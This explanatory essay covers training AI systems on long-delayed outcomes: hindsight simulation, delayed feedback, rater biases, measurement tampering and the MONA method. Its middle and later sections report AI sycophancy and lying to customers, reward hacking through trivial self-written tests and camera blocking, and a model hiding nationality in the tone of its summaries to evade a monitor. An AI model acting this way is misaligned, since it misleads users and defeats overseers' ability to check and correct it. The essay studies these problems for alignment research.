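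Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

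The timing of Todd's comparison exaggerates the pattern somewhat. In October 2026, a year-end forecast could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd says his forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too optimistic. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on total employment or economic output by now. But the timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath.

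Todd traces much of his error to one assumption. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit this kind of dependence. Before an evenly matched election, a forecaster can assume that one side will win and answer every related question accordingly. Half the time, the forecaster will get an excellent score on dozens of questions because of one lucky guess.

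An overseer's forecasts about reading programmes depend on each other in the same way, because they all rest on an assumption about which skills employers will want in 2049. Those skills depend partly on AI. If the assumption is wrong, the overseer could misjudge thousands of programmes in the same direction, however accurate it has been on unrelated questions.

### From a short record to a distant forecast

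A record of short-range forecasts can help a developer choose between overseers. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the specialists who outperformed others on nuclear weapons at five and ten years also outperformed them at 25, and the specialists on borders had no advantage at any horizon. An overseer that can't beat the base rate when it forecasts pupils' reading a year from now is unlikely to beat it when it forecasts their careers. But the study covers only two subjects, and the best forecaster may still not be accurate enough to train an AI.

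The overseer also has to answer a different type of question from those in most contests, which are only about what will happen. It needs to know how pupils' lives would differ if the district chose books instead of drills. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

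Even a good answer to such a question may not reveal cause and effect, as in the earlier example of wealthy and poor districts. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. These experiments could show whether an AI can tell prediction from causation, but not whether it is right about how reading affects children.

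An overseer with a good short-range record should therefore keep its long-range forecasts closer to the base rate than that record alone would justify. If its evidence suggests an 80% chance that a programme will succeed, and similar programmes succeed 60% of the time, it might forecast 70%. This protects districts from overconfident advice, but giving long-run evidence less weight also strengthens the measurability bias.

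It is hard to learn how much closer the forecasts should be, even from interim results. On questions about borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the base-rate rule at both five and ten years. Anyone who checked them after ten years would have seen no sign that this advantage would shrink to about a tenth by 25 years.

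## Can delayed or simulated hindsight train a better evaluator?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

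According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so these ratings are often useful, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

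A thumbs-up records how good an answer seems to someone who has just read it. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. It caught the flattery within days because it was visible in the answers. Advice that reads well but turns out badly ten years later would get the same thumbs-up, and monitoring the first weekend would not reveal the problem.

Developers can bring hindsight into training by waiting for outcomes, by training an evaluator on old decisions, or by simulating an action's consequences. Each can improve on instant ratings. But if a new action's outcome is decades away, developers can observe it only by waiting, and by then it is too late to train the AI that took the action.

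### Waiting for the outcome

To train an AI on the real effects of its advice about reading programmes, a developer would:

1. Store each recommendation, along with everything the AI had seen when it made it.
2. Wait until the pupils turn thirty.
3. Find out how they are doing and turn the result into a reward.
4. Update the current AI to make that recommendation more or less likely.

Training with hindsight is practical when consequences arrive immediately. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that act in software and get results right away. A "hindsight teacher" reassesses the agent's action given the task and the result, and the agent then learns to match that judgment without access to the result.

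Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what longer delays cost. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a learner collects than it would have by always making the best fixed choice. The cost of delay depends on whether the world stays the same. If each option's results always follow the same probabilities,

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ*]

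where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best option on average, and Gᵢ* is the largest number of results for option i that the learner is ever waiting for. Take districts whose teachers are used to whole books, where books succeed 80% of the time and drills 50%. If the AI advises one such district a year and each result takes 23 years, it is never waiting for more than 23 results. The delay therefore costs at most 0.3 × 23, or about 7 successes, however long the AI goes on learning.

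The method behind this bound feeds stored results to an ordinary learning algorithm. When the algorithm selects an option with no stored result, the system keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. In our example, it might recommend drills for 23 years in a row before getting any evidence about them.

The cost is higher if the learner can't assume anything about how results come about. Joulani and colleagues then use several copies of the learner in rotation, and each copy waits for its own result before acting again. A delay of τ decisions requires τ + 1 copies, each of which learns from only a fraction of the decisions:

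regret with delay ≤ (τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1))

Here n is the number of decisions and f(n) is the bound on regret without delay. This bound often grows with the square root of n, in which case the delay multiplies it by √(τ + 1). For one decision a year and a 23-year wait, that is √24, or about 4.9. These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues could not show that they are the best possible when the learner gets results only for the options it chose. The job market changes, even though no one is steering it to defeat predictions, so the district can't count on the case where delay adds less regret.

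These formulas measure delay in decisions, not years. If the AI advises a thousand districts a year, it could be waiting for 23,000 results, and the limit on lost successes in the less harmful case rises from 7 to 6,900. An AI that many people use can repeat a mistake many times before the first result arrives.

Joulani and colleagues also assume that the same learner is still there when the result arrives. If an outcome takes ten years and a developer releases a new model every four months, 30 models appear before the first result. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch, a pace that would produce about 50 in ten years. With a release every four months, results would arrive steadily after the tenth year, but each would concern advice from a model 30 generations old. For pupils who start at age seven and are assessed at thirty, the gap would be 69 generations.

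The old results would still show what happened when a district used a particular programme. But if today's model would never propose that programme, training it to be slightly less likely to do so changes almost nothing. The results are more useful for training an evaluator, which can then score whatever the current model proposes. The AI also has less reason to tamper with results that affect its training only indirectly.

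### Learning from old decisions

Districts have bought reading programmes for decades, so a developer need not wait for the AI's own advice to play out:

1. Collect purchases old enough for the pupils to have grown up, with the documents that officials had at the time.
2. Show the evaluator only those documents and have it score the programme each district chose.
3. Adjust the evaluator until its scores match the outcomes as closely as possible.
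4. Use it to score the AI's new proposals immediately.

The surrogate index also learns from old outcomes, but it needs a year of early results from the new programme, whereas this evaluator can score a proposal nobody has tried. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on news events in much the same way. The documents must contain no trace of what happened later, or the evaluator will learn to look for the answer in them instead of predicting it.

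Old records can also be selective. Suppose 100 districts bought whole-book programmes, which succeeded in 60 and failed in 40. Half of the 40 soon dropped the programme and stopped tracking their pupils. The records then cover 80 districts, including 60 successes, so even a perfect learner would put the success rate at 75% instead of 60%. It would prefer whole-book programmes to an alternative with complete records and a true success rate of 70%.

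A record also leaves out what would have happened if the district had chosen differently. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns only what the chosen slot machine pays. If officials bought books only where teachers were familiar with them, the evaluator's training data would show an 80% success rate and include no examples from the districts where books succeed 40% of the time. The evaluator could predict that books would do worse there, but no outcome would correct a bad prediction.

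Some randomness in past decisions would help. Suppose a lottery had given each district with unsuitable teachers a 10% chance of getting books. The evaluator could count the result from each district that got books ten times, so that it also represented nine similar districts that got something else. This correction fails if the chance was zero, and the lottery would need to have happened more than twenty years ago.

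The job market and the proposals this evaluator judges also change. Publishers wrote the old proposals to persuade school officials, but an AI in training would write the new ones to get high scores, so it would also find proposals that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly.

A developer would probably have to mix a few outcome-based scores with many ordinary judgments. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing in words how reliable the feedback on each training example is. Once the AI is in use, the developer tells it in its instructions that a highly reliable monitor is evaluating it, hoping it will behave as such a monitor would want. A developer could label some feedback "judged after the outcome" and the rest "judged in advance". But the AI would need examples in which the two kinds of feedback disagree, and for outcomes at age thirty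 those examples would all come from old programmes.

### Judging after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues give raters simulated hindsight so that they don't have to wait for real outcomes. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after a person follows the AI's advice. The rater judges the advice only after seeing the result.

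Their argument for separating prediction from judgment starts with what an instant rating measures. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, let s be the true state of the world, and let U(s, z) be how well things will go for the user on average. The state of mind matters because it influences what the user does next. Liang and colleagues compare two quantities:

- **Foresight value:** the average of U(s, z) over the worlds that the user now believes are likely.
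- **Hindsight value:** the average of U(s, z) over the worlds that the simulator considers likely.

An AI can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. False optimism doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the simulator isn't shown the conversation, because an exaggeration can change what the user buys but not the simulator's prediction of how well that purchase will turn out.

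Suppose the AI tells a school official that whole-book programmes almost always work. The official now puts the chance of success at 95% and gives the advice a high rating. A simulator that isn't given the AI's claim might generate 100 futures, with the programme succeeding in 60 of them. An official who sees those futures before rating the advice will rate it lower.

The main experiment put this into practice with shopping:

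1. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see a list of features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The simulator reveals whether the purchase has the feature. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. In another version, oracle hindsight, it reveals all of the hidden information.
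4. The customer goes through the same process with another chatbot and says which one gave better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on thousands of these comparisons, either through a reward model or directly.

Llama 3.1 70B played both the customer and the simulator, and the chatbots in training were much smaller. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, using 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

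The results are scored by true utility, which is 0 for leaving without a purchase and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For any other purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77. The table gives the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, trained with a reward model.

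| Feedback used in training | Customer rating, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained with immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked what they needed, since only such a purchase scores below zero. In one conversation, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the three had it.

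The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Honesty about shopping also seemed to carry over to other subjects. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

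| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings couldn't tell the two chatbots apart, although one was misleading people. OpenAI's trial with users had the same weakness.

There is less evidence that the simulated customer judges as people do. In a separate check on ten scenarios, it preferred the same chatbot as the majority of 30 people every time. But a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would match it on all ten scenarios about one time in twenty.

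Partial hindsight also allowed a different kind of deception. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and described it as the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and the simulated result confirmed that the racks were adjustable. Because the result didn't include the rejected products, the customer never learned about the cheaper one. Simulated hindsight can therefore omit the outcomes of rejected options, as old records do. A simulator can show what would have happened under each option, as oracle hindsight does, but only if it has that information.

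### A simulation is also a forecast

One objection is that a simulated future contains no new evidence. If the simulator gives the book programme a 60% chance of success, about 60 of every 100 simulated futures will end in success, so the developer would get the same average reward, with less noise, by using the forecast directly.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. This is a good answer to the problem of persuasion, and it also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to get the forecast from someone the AI hasn't tried to persuade. Simulation also helps when people find it easier to judge a described life than to put a value on a set of probabilities, because the simulator supplies the prediction and the rater only has to say how good the result is.

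However, the developer can't always separate the AI's recommendation from the action it recommends. When the AI recommends an existing programme, the developer can give the simulator the programme without the recommendation. But if the AI wrote the programme, the simulator has to use the AI's text to predict the effects, so the AI can exploit the simulator's errors just as it could exploit a forecaster's.

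Each "outcome" in the experiments was whether a product had a feature, and the answer was in the list the chatbot could see, so the experiments don't test how well a simulator can predict distant events. The good result with the smaller simulator shows that the method tolerates some errors about facts of this kind.

Liang and colleagues also prove that comparisons made with hindsight approach those of a rater who sees the entire future as the simulation covers more time. The proof discounts later benefits by a factor γ per step, so after N steps at most a share γᴺ⁺¹ of the total possible value remains unseen. With γ = 0.9 per year, a 23-year simulation leaves out at most 8%. But a benefit at age thirty would count for 9% as much as the same benefit at seven, so the guarantee is strong mainly because distant benefits count for little. With γ = 0.99, up to 79% could remain unseen. The proof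 also doesn't show that the simulated events are accurate.

They acknowledge that one simple query may not capture a long chain of causes. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) extends the idea by having a model write out events that could follow from a possible answer to a request, then search the resulting graph for harm that isn't immediately obvious. Training models with these projections as feedback substantially improved their alignment. An overseer could use such a graph to notice that drills might make pupils dislike reading, but a model would still have to estimate how likely that is and how much it matters.

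Developers can check some parts of a simulation against reality. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), several simulators, each built on a different model, use a description of a real person to recreate that person's side of a conversation. Judges compare their versions with the real conversation and explain what the simulators got wrong, and another model uses these comments to improve the description. The same approach could improve a simulation of how teachers react to a new programme, but to correct a simulation of the pupils at age thirty, the developer would need real adults who had used the programme as children.

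### How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

Hindsight also changes how people think about a decision. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes three experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students also learned which outcome had supposedly happened. English-speaking students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won said the same evidence had pointed to a 57% chance.

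Across all the events, being told that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether or not it really had. It also changed which facts in the account they thought had mattered. This effect, called hindsight bias, persisted when Fischhoff asked others to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

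Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. People may also be able to correct for the bias better than Fischhoff's students did. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59% at first and 49% when asked to judge as if they didn't know it, a drop as large as the usual bias.

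People can judge a decision-maker unfairly even when they know the exact odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings. A replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias.

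In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the safe choice 15.1 when he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 when he would have won. Showing raters the results of rejected options therefore gives them evidence they would otherwise lack, but it also exposes their ratings to another source of outcome bias.

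The two biases would damage training in different ways. Suppose two districts have identical records, a fair forecast for both is 60%, and the programme succeeds in only one. If a developer asks experts afterwards how promising each purchase had looked, a typical hindsight bias would produce answers of about 71% for the success and 49% for the failure. Training an evaluator on a few such answers would teach it a difference between the districts that did not exist. With outcome bias, the experts would agree that both purchases had a 60% chance of success but still say that one official had decided well and the other badly. Simulated futures could cause similar errors, since false reports of outcomes also influenced Fischhoff's students, although raters who know that a future is simulated may react less strongly.

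### Keeping luck out of the reward

A rater who has seen the outcome should rate the result rather than the decision. Training averages these ratings over many similar cases, so good and bad luck cancel out, but only if the ratings match the real value of the results. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and doing nothing 0. A programme with a 70% chance of success is worth 0.4 on average, so the AI should recommend it. If failures shock raters into giving them −3, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the AI learns to recommend doing nothing.

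Averaging doesn't remove luck that every case shares. If an economic boom raises the success rate of books from 60% to 80% and of drills from 50% to 70%, an AI rewarded for raw results will get too much credit for recommending either one. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the success rate of similar districts that chose the other programme in the same years. Books then lead by 10 points with or without the boom. The comparison would still be misleading if the boom helped keen readers more than other pupils.

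When only a few outcomes are available, the developer can base each reward on a forecast and use the outcomes only to correct the forecaster. The forecaster should record a probability before anyone knows the result, and the developer should then compare it with what happened. This limits hindsight bias because nobody has to reconstruct what they would have thought.

Luck is easiest to remove from simulations because running more futures takes little extra effort. If the simulator's forecast is 60%, the root-mean-square difference between that forecast and the result of one simulated future is about 0.49. For the average of 100 futures, it is about 0.05. But if the forecast should have been 45%, running more futures will only bring the reward closer to the incorrect 60%.

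A developer shouldn't ignore real outcomes altogether, even when they depend heavily on luck. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision if the decision-maker knew something that the judge didn't, especially if the decision-maker had a motive to hide it. An AI may be in this position. In the earlier example of publishers' pilot studies, the overseer expected programmes with strong pilots to succeed 75% of the time, but the AI had learned to pick ones that succeed only 30% of the time. A single failure is 2.8 times as likely if the AI is doing this as if the overseer is right. Five independent failures out of five are about 170 times as likely. They would be strong evidence against the AI's advice, but for the reading programmes that evidence would arrive 23 years after the districts had followed the advice.

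## Should an AI be rewarded for outcomes or for the overseer's forecast?

Observed outcomes can correct an overseer's mistakes, but they are not automatically the safer reward, because the reward depends on what somebody records. To find out how pupils are doing at thirty, a district would have to send a survey or look up their earnings. An AI could improve the survey results by recommending a better reading programme, or by recommending a programme whose publisher keeps in touch only with the pupils who did well. Both would earn a high reward, so training would reinforce whichever the AI found.

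An outcome reward also encourages plans that people don't understand. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the move was good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. If the measure of success is flawed, a baffling plan may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which.

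### When the AI changes the reading

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad result look good. It introduces four datasets for testing whether a detector can tell real successes from faked ones.

In the simplest set, short computer programs simulate a robbery. A vault starts with a diamond inside, and a robber and a protector take turns acting. Three checks then look for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond" in the list of contents. In one faked success, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. Another set contains stories about an AI that must meet a profit target, and in some the AI forges the bank's website.

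The detector learns from the measurements, without the true answers, on some examples simple enough for people to rule out tampering and others where tampering may have happened. One method finds cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with some of them, and applies what it learns there to cases where they all agree. Methods of this kind beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers. They did worst on the most realistic dataset, made up of computer functions that passed all their tests and might still be wrong.

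Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their examples by hand. Two years later, leading models were doing similar things unprompted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers exploited bugs in their scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. When METR asked the models about this behaviour, their answers showed that they knew users would object. Instructions may not help much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists trials in which reward hacking occurred 80% of the time under the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

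More training on the same reward doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of small grid-based games in which researchers show the model one score and keep a second, hidden score for safety. Without any training on the games, leading models got high visible scores while failing on the hidden ones. In separate training runs, smaller models settled on a strategy that earned reward before they came across the safe one.

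### Rewarding a step for where it seems to lead

The main alternative is to reward each step according to whether the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Christiano proposed a version of this in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes an AI, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

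Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by the lesser of his own ability and Hugh's. Christiano hoped to raise that limit by imagining a better-equipped Hugh, with many assistants, powerful computers and far more time than he would have for any real decision. In exchange for accepting the limit, Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, but Arthur has no reason to hide problems from Hugh.

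Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. An overseer who only says which reading programme is likely to be best could similarly favour one that occasionally does serious harm.

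In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued more broadly that AI could help with decisions whose results take decades if people judged the reasoning behind each step. An AI trained this way would also have no outcome measure to game. They compared AI training with engineering. People expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although nobody had seen it work before.

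They worried that developers would not stick to this approach. A developer can almost always raise a system's score on a measure by training the whole system on that measure, and AI for images and language had already moved from carefully structured designs to systems trained this way. A commenter doubted that anyone running a process-based system would resist the pressure to do the same.

### How MONA changes the objective

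Scoring every step doesn't by itself remove the AI's incentive to tamper. If training adds up the scores, the AI can earn reward for an early step that makes a later step score well. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps.

Let sₜ be the situation at step t, aₜ the AI's action and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

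r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[ Σⱼ γʲ⁻ᵗ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all later steps j, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA looks for the action that maximises

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The AI can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

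Suppose an AI writes a reading test, then writes lessons and is rewarded for them according to how well pupils do on that test. It can write a thorough test or a very easy one.

| Test | Overseer's score for the test | Later reward for the lessons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Very easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy test because its total reward is higher. When MONA trains the AI to write tests, it compares only the rewards for that step, 0.9 for the thorough test and 0.7 for the easy one, so the AI learns to write the thorough test. The AI then learns to write the best lessons for that test. The overseer doesn't have to notice that an easy test makes the lessons look good.

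Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a general version of this. An AI has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its reward through that thing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while with MONA it has an incentive to control only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An AI trained with MONA therefore still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer.

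### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, each designed to allow a particular kind of cheating. Both methods used the same rewards within each comparison.

The first was a programming task much like the reading-test example. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

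In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA averaged roughly 0.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning averaged more.

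A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none in either model's summaries, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low compared with her income, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little money to spare. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the model to hide the information, because the model still hid it in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

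The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a small grid in which the agent earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to push in only one, but it can block the camera with a box and then push in both. The overseer's approval came from a policy that played as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

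| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also changed the behaviour of an agent that always cheated at the start of training, so it does more than stop an agent from discovering how to cheat. The agent was more likely to cheat when it was allowed to optimise over more steps. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but even with large errors they found a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

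These results show that the method works when the cheating takes at least two steps and the overseer's approval is reasonable. They don't show how often such cheating would occur in practice, because the researchers built the environments to produce it, and the two with language models had only two steps. In a fourth environment, an auction where agents could collude, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

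### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary according to the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to use tone to steer the copy toward decisions based on nationality. The model cheated again, even though the training was still short-sighted, because the approval depended on results.

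More skilled forecasters can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how much reward a loan summary will earn. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer, who needed to know whether the plan was good, then approves the summary without learning why it will succeed.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without seeing what it leads to, and approve it only if they understand why it would help. The researchers consider it even safer, but more restrictive, to approve only steps that would help the overseers finish the task themselves. Approving actions based on simulated results is riskier, and approving them based on real results amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

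They therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues, whose raters judge advice after seeing simulated consequences. If a chatbot lies about a television's features and the customer believes it, MONA can't prevent the cheating because it happens within one conversation. Simulated hindsight can expose that lie, but it could also reward a model for arranging a result that only looks good, a problem that MONA addresses.

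### What the AI can no longer learn

An AI trained with MONA can't learn from later success that the overseer undervalued a step. Suppose that, among districts with suitable teachers, whole books succeed in 80% and drills in 50%, but the overseer gives books only a 40% chance of success. An AI trained on the overseer's forecasts will recommend drills, no matter how well books would have done. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its value surprised people.

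An AI can outperform the overseer whose forecasts it is trained on. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval accurately forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, an AI that maximises the MONA objective will do at least as well as the expert. It may do better because it can consider many more first steps than the expert would, and recognising a good plan is often easier than thinking of one. If the approval accurately forecasts how well the best possible policy would do after each action, MONA finds an optimal policy, but real overseers will fall short of that accuracy.

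MONA gives up less than it seems to when the outcome is how pupils' lives are going at age thirty, because those outcomes would arrive too late for any developer to train the AI on them. It does give up what the AI could have learned from pilot studies and first-year test results, which arrive early enough to be useful but are also the results the AI could most easily learn to manipulate.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking, and that the loss in performance wasn't worth it. The cheating that METR reported a few months later strengthens the case for some remedy, but not necessarily for MONA, because exploiting a bug in scoring code may take only one step.

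MONA also removes only one reason to cheat. An AI may still pursue long-term aims without being rewarded for it, if it already has such aims or learns to plan for itself. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who raised a similar objection to short-sighted training in 2020.

### Outcomes for the forecaster, forecasts for the AI

A developer could try to keep some benefits of both rewards by rewarding the AI based on forecasts and using outcomes only to correct the forecaster. The developer would not change past rewards, but the corrected forecaster would score the AI's later actions.

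The forecaster can then learn that it has undervalued whole books, and tampering with the results can't increase the AI's reward for an action it has already taken. Ought suggested a related compromise for an AI that gives business advice. People would first decide which actions looked good, and predictions of long-term results would determine the choice among those that looked about equally good.

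The closest experiment is Heath's extension of Camera Dropbox, which replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from recorded games. One model predicted the chance that an action belonged to a game played as intended, another predicted the chance that it belonged to a game with cheating, and the reward was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so this is weak evidence of safety. The run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. More importantly, the method relied on records of which games involved cheating, which a developer often wouldn't know.

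Without that knowledge, the compromise can slowly bring back the incentive it was meant to remove. In the earlier example, missing records made whole-book programmes seem to succeed 75% of the time instead of 60%. A forecaster that started with the correct figure would move toward the wrong one as it retrained on such records. The AI would then get more reward for recommending publishers who lose touch with their failures.

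As shown earlier, rewarding an AI for perfect forecasts gives the same average reward as rewarding it for outcomes. So if the forecaster perfectly predicts the recorded outcome, an action that will inflate the record gets the AI the same average reward as if the developer had rewarded it for the record directly. Better forecasting therefore strengthens the incentive to inflate the record if the forecaster is predicting the recorded outcome instead of the actual one.

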